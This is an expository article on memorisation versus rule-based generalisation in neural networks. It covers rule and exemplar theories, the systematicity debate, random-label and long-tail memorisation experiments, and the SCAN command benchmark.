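# Memorisation and systematic generalisation in neural networks, and why wider data coverage can hurt performance on new combinations

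## What a network must do to handle a combination it has never seen

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by links. Each link has a number called its weight, and each unit adds up its inputs after each has been multiplied by the weight of its link. The network learns through a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are right for a set of examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began, although some networks now have trillions of weights.

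Combinatorial generalisation means giving correct answers for combinations of features that were absent from training. For instance, a network shows it by correctly naming a green circle after training on green diamonds and purple circles. Few training sets contain every combination, so the ability matters almost anywhere people use networks. A perfect score on the training examples does not guarantee it, because the network may have stored the answers rather than found the rule that connects inputs to answers. Only testing on inputs from outside the training set can show which it did.

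Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, found cases where more varied examples pushed networks away from the rule. Networks that had encountered a feature value in one setting did worse on a new combination containing that value than networks that had never encountered the value.

### Training, and two kinds of test

Training usually starts from random weights. The network computes an output for each example, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between that output and the correct one into a single number. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. This procedure lowers the error on the examples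 without requiring the weights it reaches to implement a rule.

Researchers normally test a network on randomly chosen examples that were held out of training. If the training set contains photographs of green diamonds, the test set contains different photographs of green diamonds. A network that has stored irrelevant details of particular photographs may fail this test, but one that has learned what each combination in the training set looks like, and which answer belongs to it, will pass even if it cannot handle a new combination.

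The second kind of test withholds a whole combination. The training set contains no green circles, and the test set contains only green circles. A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In their work with photographs of faces, Dasgupta and colleagues used the first test to screen out networks that had simply learned nothing. They dropped every network that did poorly on new examples of familiar combinations, then looked at how the rest did on the withheld combination.

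### The colour-and-shape grid

Dasgupta and colleagues explain their experiment with a small invented world. Each object is green or purple, and either a diamond or a circle. Whatever their shape, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", made-up words that are new to both people and networks.

| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | dax | dax (withheld from training) |
| **Purple** | fep | fep |

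Colour and shape are features, properties that vary from one input to the next. Green is a value of colour, and circle is a value of shape. A combination has one value for each feature, so it corresponds to one cell of the grid. Colour is the label feature here because it determines the correct answer (Dasgupta and colleagues call this feature the discriminant). Shape is a distractor, a feature that the correct answer does not depend on.

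Two measures describe how much of the grid a training set fills. Value coverage is the number of feature values that appear in training, and combination coverage is the number of combinations that do. A training set with green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles covers all four values but only three of the four possible combinations. Without the purple circles, it would cover three values and two combinations.

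The gap between the two measures grows in larger worlds. Ten features with two values each give 20 values and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Two objects that differ in every feature cover all 20 values but leave 1,022 combinations unseen.

### Three ways to fit the same examples

Suppose the training set consists of one green diamond, one purple diamond and one purple circle. Three quite different learners can name all of them correctly.

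Memorisation is fitting a training example using information specific to that example, which does not carry over to others. A pure memoriser keeps a look-up table with an entry for each object. Networks can memorise a good deal, including randomly assigned labels.

A rule-based learner classifies items using the fewest features that account for the training labels. Colour alone accounts for them, but shape alone does not, since one diamond is a dax and the other a fep. The learner therefore uses colour and ignores shape.

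An exemplar-based learner also keeps its examples, but it compares each new object with all of them, across all features, and picks the name whose examples are most similar. What it has stored does carry over to new objects. The simplest way to score similarity is to give one point for every value that the object shares with a stored example, and to add up the points for each name:

| Object | Look-up table | Colour rule | Comparison with examples |
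|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (in training) | dax | dax | dax, by 2 points to 1 |
| Purple diamond (in training) | fep | fep | fep, by 3 points to 1 |
| Purple circle (in training) | fep | fep | fep, by 3 points to 0 |
| Green circle (withheld) | no entry | dax | tie, 1 point each |

All the learners are right on the first three rows, so further testing on those rows would not distinguish them. On the fourth row, the look-up table has no entry and the rule gives "dax". The comparison gives a tie, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Another measure of similarity, or extra copies of one of the objects, would break the tie, but the irrelevant shape would still pull the answer towards "fep". Dasgupta and colleagues designed their experiment around this pull, comparing three training sets that fill the grid in different ways.

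Any correct answer on the fourth row counts as combinatorial generalisation, however the learner reached it. An exemplar-based learner, for example, gets a withheld combination right whenever the nearest examples happen to have the right name. Systematic generalisation is narrower because it requires the correct answers to come from applying one rule to every combination. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, note that some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms, and that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic.

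### Where the distinction comes from

Rules and exemplars come from the psychology of categories, the study of how people decide that something is a bird or a chair. Rule-based accounts are among the oldest. According to *REFRESH*, a paper on perceptual similarity, psychologists neglected them for a long time after finding that category membership is graded. For example, people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Later work weakened this objection by showing that people will also give graded answers if they are unsure which of several sharp rules is correct and average over them.

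In exemplar theory, people and animals classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember, without using a rule. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, gives the example of a vervet monkey that sees a shape in the sky and checks it against every eagle it remembers, one at a time. Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model is a well-known version of the theory. *Is Generalization General?* describes it as a model in which people store examples from each category and compute how similar a new item is to them. In a third family of theories, people compare the new item with a prototype, an average or most typical member of the category.

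From this work, Dasgupta and colleagues drew a distinction based on how many features enter the decision. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning* makes the same distinction between sorting by a rule, which can rely on a subset of the features, and exemplar and prototype theories, in which every feature contributes. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the two styles as ends of a continuum and cite evidence that people use both. Individuals also seem to differ. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* recounts an experiment in which the order of the training items strongly affected people who tended to look for rules but did not affect people who tended to learn by example.

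### Why the data do not settle the answer

Two ways of naming the whole grid fit all three training objects, one in which the green circle is a dax and one in which it is a fep. No number of extra photographs of green diamonds would rule out either. With two possible names and *u* empty cells, 2ᵘ ways of naming the whole grid fit the training data equally well, so twenty empty cells leave more than a million.

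A learner that gives an answer for a combination it has never seen must be relying on its inductive bias as well as the data. Griffiths and colleagues define inductive bias as the factors that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others. In their example puzzle, the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and the task is to name another valid string. Two people might give different answers that both fit the evidence. One might offer "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, and the other might offer "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original.

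Researchers can change a network's bias while keeping its training data fixed. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) did this in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, using a task that the psychologist Gary Marcus devised in 1998. The network receives a five-digit binary number and must copy it. All 16 training numbers are even, so their last digit is always 0, and all 16 test numbers are odd. People who see only even examples typically copy odd numbers without trouble.

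Mitchell and Bowers trained two networks, each with a single layer of weights. The first had a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions. The second was convolutional, so it applied the same small set of weights at every position. Both copied the training numbers perfectly. Averaged over 100 training runs, the first network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the convolutional network copied 100%.

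The reason lies in gradient descent. For a weight *w* on a link from an input with activity *x*, the update has the form

Δ*w* = −η · δ · *x*,

where η is the step size and δ measures the error at the other end of the link. The last input was 0 in every training example, so every update to its weights was 0 as well. They kept their random starting values, and the first network's response to a final 1 depended on those values. In the convolutional network the same weights had already learned to copy a 1 at the other positions.

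Marcus's task is harder than the green circle in one respect, because a 1 in the last position is a new value that appears in no training example. The standard test of combinatorial generalisation uses values that the network has met in other combinations, so training could change the weights for those values. The lesson about bias still applies. Mitchell and Bowers also suggest that people find the task easy only because copying stands out to them. They expect that people would struggle too if arbitrary symbols replaced the digits and the output put them in a different order, but they did not test this.

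### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The dispute over combinations predates these experiments and began as a dispute about the mind. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining human thought with neural networks, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They started from the observation that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might understand only one of these sentences, because each entry can be memorised without the others, but every native speaker who understands one understands both.

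The theory that the mind manipulates symbols with parts explains this. To represent the first sentence, a mind needs symbols for John, the girl and loving, and a way of ordering them, which is also all it needs to represent the second. A network may represent each sentence as a pattern of activity that has no parts in common with the other. Such a network could be set up to handle both sentences or only one, so the theory that minds are networks does not explain why we never find minds that can handle only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe how the brain implements a symbol system.

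Correct behaviour alone does not answer this argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A look-up table with four entries can handle this language, but it does not explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and never just three.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave one connectionist reply in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He objected that the argument would apply equally to networks that implement a symbol system, which everyone agrees can combine parts. He also trained one network to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and the 125 matching passive ones into patterns over 13 units. A second network learned to turn the active pattern into the passive pattern for 75 of the pairs. It then transformed all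 50 remaining active sentences correctly, which a look-up table of the 75 training pairs could not have done, and it did so without first taking the patterns apart into words.

The result is real but limited, because the first network had already trained on all 250 sentences and only the transformation was new. Chalmers also notes that people can learn the passive without seeing more than half of all possible sentences. Showing that a network can be systematic also does not explain why systematicity is a law of thought, which is what Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had asked. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might lack systematicity too. He thought the relevant question was whether normal development reliably produces a systematic network, and he conceded that nobody yet had an account of that.

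Griffiths and colleagues judge that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, while Goodale and Mascarenhas maintain that the challenge remains unmet. They differ partly because Griffiths and colleagues look at what networks do, whereas Goodale and Mascarenhas mainly ask for an explanation. Tests on withheld combinations measure behaviour, so a high score would leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open. A low score, however, is direct evidence that a particular network, trained in a particular way, is not systematic.

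### When a rule is worth having

Whether rule-based learning is better depends on the problem. It suits problems where many combinations are missing from training and the same rule holds in all of them. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that an exemplar-based learner does poorly on these problems because it depends on every feature, including irrelevant ones.

Storing individual examples works better than following a rule when the world contains many rare exceptions. Suppose green circles are feps, contrary to the colour rule, and a large training set contains only one green circle. A learner that follows the colour rule because it fits nearly all the data will name every green circle wrongly, while a learner that stored the one example will name them correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that rules over-generalise on long-tailed data, in which individually rare cases together make up a large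 share of the whole. English speakers need both abilities, because they form the past tense of a new verb such as "to google" with the rule that adds *-ed* but have to memorise "went" as the past tense of "go".

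## Networks that fit random labels and still learn rules

A network that stores exceptions such as "went" needs spare capacity. Traditional theory treated that capacity as a danger, because a model with enough weights to store every training example can fit them all without finding a rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured the capacity of ordinary image networks by training them on random labels.

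### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the correct labels and once with a random label on every photograph, so that a cat might be labelled "automobile". The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise them, but they held no information about new photographs. Everything else, including the size of the network and the settings of gradient descent, stayed the same.

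| Network | Correct labels: training | Correct labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

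Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for the test. Yet they had memorised almost every training label, which took only slightly longer than learning the correct ones. A larger Inception network memorised 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks could even fit labels attached to images of random noise.

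Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple network, with two layers and 2*n* + *d* weights, can fit any labels on *n* different examples, each described by *d* numbers. Their construction projects the examples onto a line, giving each a different position, and sorts them from left to right. It then gives each example a unit that is inactive to the left of a threshold and grows steadily more active to the right of it. Each threshold lies to the left of its own example and to the right of any earlier ones. Only the first unit responds to the first example, so its output weight can be set to give the right answer there. The second example activates the first two units, and the second unit's output weight can be set to correct any error left by the first. Repeating this step along the line fits every example. The small Inception network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for every training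 photograph, far more than the construction needs.

The result undermined the usual explanations of why networks do well on new data. One of them relies on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. If the measure is low, a model that does well in training is guaranteed to do nearly as well on the test. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so it gives no useful guarantee. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper on the same puzzle, concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though the class of models it chooses from is not simple.

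Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation, another proposed explanation, helped only modestly. Regularisation techniques discourage complicated solutions, for example by penalising large weights. Inception scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test with a weight penalty and randomly cropped training images, and 85.75% without either.

This does not show that networks memorise when the labels are correct. A look-up table would score at chance on new photographs whichever labels it stored, whereas Inception reached almost 86% when trained on correct labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted every mixture, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. The networks must have learned the remaining regularity while memorising the labels that broke it.

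### Patterns come before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks treat real data the way they treat noise. They had no formal definition of memorisation, so they used the behaviour of networks trained on noise as their reference for it and looked for differences in networks trained on real data.

If a network stored its training examples like a look-up table, they would all be equally hard to learn. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. The easy examples presumably fit simple patterns that the network learns within the first pass. When random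 noise replaced the images, the error counts varied between examples about as much as they would by chance.

As the training set grew, the time needed to reach 100% training accuracy rose much more steeply for noise than for real data. Each extra noise example is one more item to store, while an extra real example mostly repeats patterns the network has already learned.

Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned function was. They counted the examples for which a small change to the input would change the network's answer, since a function with many such examples has many boundaries close to the data. Networks trained on noise had far more of these examples than networks trained on real data. They concluded from these results that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They also found that suitable regularisation could make noise harder to fit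 without hurting accuracy on real test data.

These experiments show that networks do not handle real photographs purely by memorising them, but not how much they still memorise after learning the patterns. The contrast with noise is also not absolute, because networks given real images with random labels still made some use of shared patterns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) followed this up by training networks on random labels and then retraining them on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned properties of the images, and sometimes hurt it, because the later layers had become too specialised.

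### When storing a rare example helps

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that storing the examples that don't fit the patterns is useful, even if networks learn the patterns first and get most of their accuracy from them. He modelled long-tailed data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare.

Suppose one training photograph labelled "truck" shows a fire engine from above, and no other truck in the training set looks like it. A learner cannot tell whether the label is a mistake or the photograph is the only example of a rare kind of truck. Memorising a mistake affects few other photographs, because few resemble it, but if the example is a rare kind of truck, the test set may contain more of them, and a learner that ignored it will get them wrong. When such examples make up a large share of the data, a learner has to memorise them to get close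 to the best possible accuracy, and it will memorise some mistakes too.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real photographs. They defined how far a training procedure memorises example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, by leaving that example out:

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *xᵢ* after training with *i*] − Pr[correct on *xᵢ* after training without *i*].

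The probabilities come from random differences between training runs, such as the starting weights. If 90% of networks name a photograph correctly when it is in their training set, and only 20% do when it is missing, the photograph's score is 0.7. A typical photograph scores close to 0, because networks can predict its label from the rest of the data.

Applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the photographs. For any given photograph, about 1,400 networks trained on it and about 600 did not, so the same networks provided an estimate for every photograph.

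About 32% of the ImageNet training photographs had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The high-scoring photographs were a mixture of unusual examples and outliers or mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with much less variety.

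A difference of 0.8 points is small, and it does not show how the memorised photographs help. So Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, which is the same subtraction applied to accuracy on a test photograph. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training photograph substantially raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class. The pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those photographs depended strongly on only one training photograph. In most pairs, the two photographs looked similar.

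Their score is high whenever the remaining data do not reveal an example's label, even if learning that example helps the network label others. Those useful cases look more like exemplar-based learning, in which a learner names a new fire engine by comparing it with one in memory, than like storing isolated answers.

Feldman and Zhang also disputed the conclusion that regularisation can remove memorisation without hurting performance. They pointed out that Arpit and colleagues' regularised networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. Feldman's theory also has limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

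### A model with rules and facts

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built an artificial task in which the experimenter knows which examples follow a rule and which are exceptions. Real photographs are not marked this way, which makes it hard to measure how well a network learns both kinds.

Each input **x** is a list of *d* random numbers. A hidden list of weights **w**⋆ defines the rule, which gives the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of **w**⋆·**x**. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows the rule. The remaining share ε are "facts", whose labels come from a fair coin. The learner receives all the examples together without being told which are facts, and the task has two measures of error:

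- Memorisation error is the fraction of the facts in the training set that the trained model gets wrong.
- Generalisation error is the probability that the model disagrees with the rule on a new random input.

A model that draws a single straight boundary cannot keep both errors low. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because the coin ignores the rule. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel regression, which has more room. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarity to every training input:

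*f*(**x**) = Σ *w*ᵥ *K*(**x**, **x**ᵥ).

The function *K*, called the kernel, measures similarity. Training chooses the weights *w*ᵥ to minimise the errors on the training labels plus a penalty λ on complicated solutions.

A simple kernel shows how one model can hold both kinds of information. Let ρ be the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs, and let

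*K* = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

The first term is linear, so the training examples' contributions add up to one straight boundary, which can match the rule. The second term acts almost entirely on one example at a time. With *d* = 10,000, two unrelated inputs typically overlap by about 0.01, which squaring reduces to 0.0001, while an input's overlap with itself stays at 1. The model can therefore use the second term to correct its answer on one fact while barely changing its answers elsewhere. Farné and colleagues showed that, for random inputs of very high dimension, a broad class of kernels affects the two errors only through μ₁ and μ⋆.

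A larger penalty λ makes the model forget facts. It can also improve the rule, because a model that works less hard to fit random labels is less distorted by them. When the training error is the squared difference between output and label, the best penalty for the rule satisfies

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

as long as this makes λ positive. The penalty and the private term are interchangeable as far as the rule is concerned, since only their sum matters. For the facts they have opposite effects, because the private term stores them and the penalty erases them.

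The best kernel has just enough of the private term to satisfy the equation with almost no penalty. It recalls every fact and follows the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With a smaller private term, the model needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and it fails to recall some facts. With a larger one, it recalls every fact but does worse on the rule. The bracket in the equation is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and about 5.3 when half are, so the best kernel gives more weight to the private term as the share of facts grows.

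Despite this success, the kernel model learns the rule more slowly than the best possible method when data are plentiful. With squared error and some facts in the data, a hundred times as many examples eventually reduce the kernel model's generalisation error by a factor of ten, whereas the best method would reduce it by a factor of a hundred. That method is judged only on the rule and does not have to recall the facts. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate and also recall the facts.

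The kernels in this theory are fixed in advance, while ordinary networks learn how to represent inputs. To see whether that matters, Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The facts were 1,228 photographs of automobiles with random labels, in a training set of 6,144 photographs. The test used 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

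They trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, each with about 2.7 million weights, then froze all but the final layer and refitted it with many penalties. With a random, untrained two-layer network, the penalty that gave the best test accuracy left the model unable to reproduce a substantial fraction of the automobile labels. Training the two-layer network improved both recall and test accuracy, but some conflict between them remained. In the trained four-layer network the conflict disappeared, and the final layer with the lowest test error still reproduced every automobile label.

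The two networks differed in more than depth, and Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone made the difference. The task may also be easier with photographs than with the theory's artificial inputs. Automobiles look very different from cats and dogs, so a network can separate the facts from the rule, whereas in the artificial task the inputs for both come from the same random distribution.

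### More examples can slow learning down

In the tasks so far, random labels compete with the rule. But *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) found that extra examples can cause trouble even when they all follow the rule. The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Their main task comes from a method for aligning genetic sequences. The network receives two strings of five letters, each A, C, G or T, and must produce a 6 × 6 table of scores. The top row and left column are fixed. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers: the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two corresponding letters match or minus 4 if not; the entry above, minus 5; and the entry to the left, minus 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

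So and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000, out of about a million possible pairs of strings. They recorded how many weight updates each network needed to get about 98% of the tables right on pairs outside the training set. Networks with very small training sets never reached this accuracy. Above the minimum size, the number of updates first fell as the training set grew and then rose again, so networks learned fastest from a training set of intermediate size. Networks that multiplied three-digit numbers showed no such rise.

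The result concerns speed and does not mean that larger training sets led to worse final accuracy. Each update used 160 examples regardless of the training set's size, so one pass through 5,000 examples took about 31 updates, and one pass through 100,000 took 625. When So and colleagues counted passes instead of updates, the slowdown disappeared, and larger training sets needed fewer passes.

To separate learning the rule from memorisation, they added four random binary digits to the end of each correct answer. The digits stayed fixed during training, so a network could learn them only by storing them. With larger training sets, networks learned the long table before the four digits, just as Arpit and colleagues had described networks learning patterns before noise. The random digits also took longer to learn as the number of examples grew, so having to store individual examples may contribute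 to the slowdown.

In a simpler task called Rule 90, So and colleagues found a second possible cause. Rule 90 turns a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, into a new row in which a cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. If the starting rows are random, one neighbour alone doesn't help predict the answer, so a network has to combine both before it can do better than guessing. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will by accident predict the answer slightly better than chance. This correlation gives the network an easy first step, but it weakens as the sample grows.

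So and colleagues tested the idea by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones, where a single neighbour carries some information. With large training sets, these networks needed far fewer updates to master the rule on ordinary random rows. However, restricting the rows also changed other properties of the inputs. The team has not measured comparable accidental patterns in the alignment task, so their explanation is better supported for Rule 90 than for the result that prompted it.

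### What the test sets leave out

None of the photograph experiments withheld a combination from training, and Farné and colleagues' artificial task also drew its test inputs from the same source as its training inputs. A network could therefore pass these tests by relying on conjunctions, parts of its representation that each respond to only one combination.

The alignment task comes closer, because every test pair of strings is new as a whole. But So and colleagues chose the training pairs at random and did not withhold any smaller combinations of letters. In a training set of 5,000, any given two letters in any given two positions occur together about 300 times.

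Whether memorised examples help or hurt on combinations missing from the training data is a separate question. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that memorising rare examples can help a model combine their features. Dasgupta and colleagues found that a familiar feature value can bias a model towards the wrong answer.

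## The SCAN commands, where a known word fails in new phrases

An experimenter can withhold combinations cleanly only if the task is small enough to list every combination and its correct answer. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) built such a task from short commands and named it SCAN. It became a standard test of whether a network can use a familiar word in a new phrase.

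### Commands and their actions

In SCAN, a network reads a command and must produce the matching sequence of actions. Six basic commands stand for one action each: "walk", "run", "look", "jump", "turn left" and "turn right". Other words modify or join them. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, while "around left" puts one left turn before it and repeats the pair four times. "And" joins two commands in the order given, and "after" reverses their order. So the command

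jump opposite left after walk around left

becomes

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

The grammar has 13 words and six actions, and produces 20,910 commands. The action word is one feature and the modifier another, so "jump twice" is a combination of features, as a green circle is. Unlike the grid of colours and shapes, SCAN has no distractor, because every word affects the correct output.

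Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce one action at a time. They tried 180 designs, usually with five training runs each, on four splits of the commands into training and test sets. The table's third column gives the best accuracy any design reached on each split, and the last column gives the accuracy of the design that did best overall.

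| Split | What the test withholds | Best design for the split | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Longer outputs | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command that contains "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

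In the last two splits, the networks still trained on the withheld word or phrase by itself, along with all the commands that did not contain it. Lake and Baroni repeated the word or phrase until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the networks knew it well.

### Why the "jump" split counts against a learned rule

A network can score 99.8% on the random split by joining familiar pieces, so the score doesn't show that it has mastered the grammar. Lake and Baroni retrained the best overall design on smaller random samples, and it scored about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% after 2% and 93% after 4%. Even in the 2% sample, each test command without "and" or "after" appeared in the training set eight times on average, either alone or as half of a longer command, and none was missing. For the longer test commands, the network therefore only had to translate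 two familiar halves and put them together.

The "jump" split removes those familiar pieces. A person who knows what "twice" means can carry out "jump twice" as soon as they know what "jump" means. The network had learned "jump", and it had learned to respond to "twice" after "walk", "run" and "look". Yet in a typical training run it got only two of the longer "jump" commands right, and both began with a plain "jump" followed by "and". What it had learned about "twice" did not carry over to a new verb. The same design scored 99.7% on the random split, so that score is not evidence that the network had learned a rule that works for any verb.

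"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action also appears in the output for other commands. "Walk left" produces LTURN WALK, so the networks saw LTURN inside many longer sequences, whereas they saw JUMP only as the output for a one-word command. They still made errors on the "turn left" split that a learner with a rule would be unlikely to make. A typical run made 45 errors, all in commands where one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

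On the split with longer test outputs, nearly all the networks' successes were on the shorter ones. To check whether the networks were stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions. The best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but early stopping does not explain the many errors that remained.

Lake and Baroni then added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested the network on the rest. It got 38.3% right with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. Covering more combinations helped, but a learner that already had the rules would need only enough examples to see that "jump" works like the other verbs, and eight different commands should be plenty. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network generalises well from examples, but not in the all-or-nothing way a rule would.

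These results don't show that training on "jump" alone hurt performance. A network never trained on the word would have no basis for matching it to an action, so SCAN offers no zero-shot condition for comparison. Dasgupta and colleagues' design includes one and compares it with partial exposure, where the familiar value has appeared only with the other label.

### What networks do with exceptions

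Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, looked for cases where a network applies a rule even though its training examples contradict it. Children do this when they say "goed" instead of "went", which psychologists have taken as evidence that the children have learned a rule.

Their artificial language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Remove_first" takes two strings and drops the first, and "echo" repeats the last letter of a string, so "echo remove_first A , B C" produces B C C. Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of operations and changed the correct answer whenever the two occurred together. For this pair, the training set gave A B C. A network that answers B C C is combining the two operations as it learned them elsewhere, while one that answers A B C has stored something specific to the pair.

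In the main experiment, exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer operation in each pair. Hupkes and colleagues found that, at the peak during training, a recurrent network gave the rule's answer to 68% of exceptions, a convolutional network to 79% and a transformer to 88%. The convolutional network and the transformer later learned the exceptions, much as Arpit and colleagues' networks had learned patterns before noise. The recurrent network often stopped giving the rule's answer without learning the exception.

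Whether the networks followed the rule or memorised the exceptions depended on the share of exceptions. At 0.5%, the networks hardly ever gave the rule's answer and learned the exceptions directly. At 0.01%, the recurrent network and the transformer were still following the rule when training ended, and only the convolutional network had memorised some of the exceptions.

These networks behaved as if they had rules, but only over a narrow range of string lengths. The strings in training had at most five letters. When Hupkes and colleagues tested the operations on longer strings, the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six letters. The transformer's accuracy declined more slowly and reached zero only for strings of more than nine letters. A learner that had mastered "reverse" as a single operation should not depend so heavily on the length of the string.

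### Is the "jump" test fair?

Lake and Baroni themselves raised the objection that the training data in the "jump" split may not show that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A learner could treat "jump" as a special command that never combines with anything and still fit every training example.

The networks represented "jump" differently from the other commands. Lake and Baroni compared the internal patterns that commands produced, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The command most similar to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the command most similar to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

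In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested the objection by giving networks more verbs to learn from. In the original "jump" split, only three other verbs behave like "jump" and appear in longer commands. They added more, such as "swim" and "clap", without enlarging the training set, and still showed "jump" only by itself. As the number of verbs grew, ordinary recurrent networks and transformers improved until they were nearly perfect on the unchanged test. The internal representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs.

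Higher value coverage helps here, but the new verbs had to appear in enough phrases. The transformers struggled when most of these verbs appeared in only one longer command each. Larger transformers also tended to do worse on "jump", although they were nearly perfect on a random split. Patel and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise such small datasets.

They also trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then continued its training on the original SCAN data. When they let all the weights change in the second stage, it did very poorly on "jump". When they let only the embedding and output layers change, which link the network to particular words and actions, it was nearly perfect. The first stage had produced a network that could handle a new verb, but further training on the original data destroyed that ability unless most of the weights stayed fixed.

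The reply to the objection is that people can generalise from equally little evidence. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports an experiment in which 25 people learned an invented language whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. Four of its words each stand for a colour, and the other three are functions, such as "fep", which repeats the preceding colour three times. The participants studied 14 examples, in which one colour word appeared only by itself, and then answered 10 new instructions with the examples still on the screen. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

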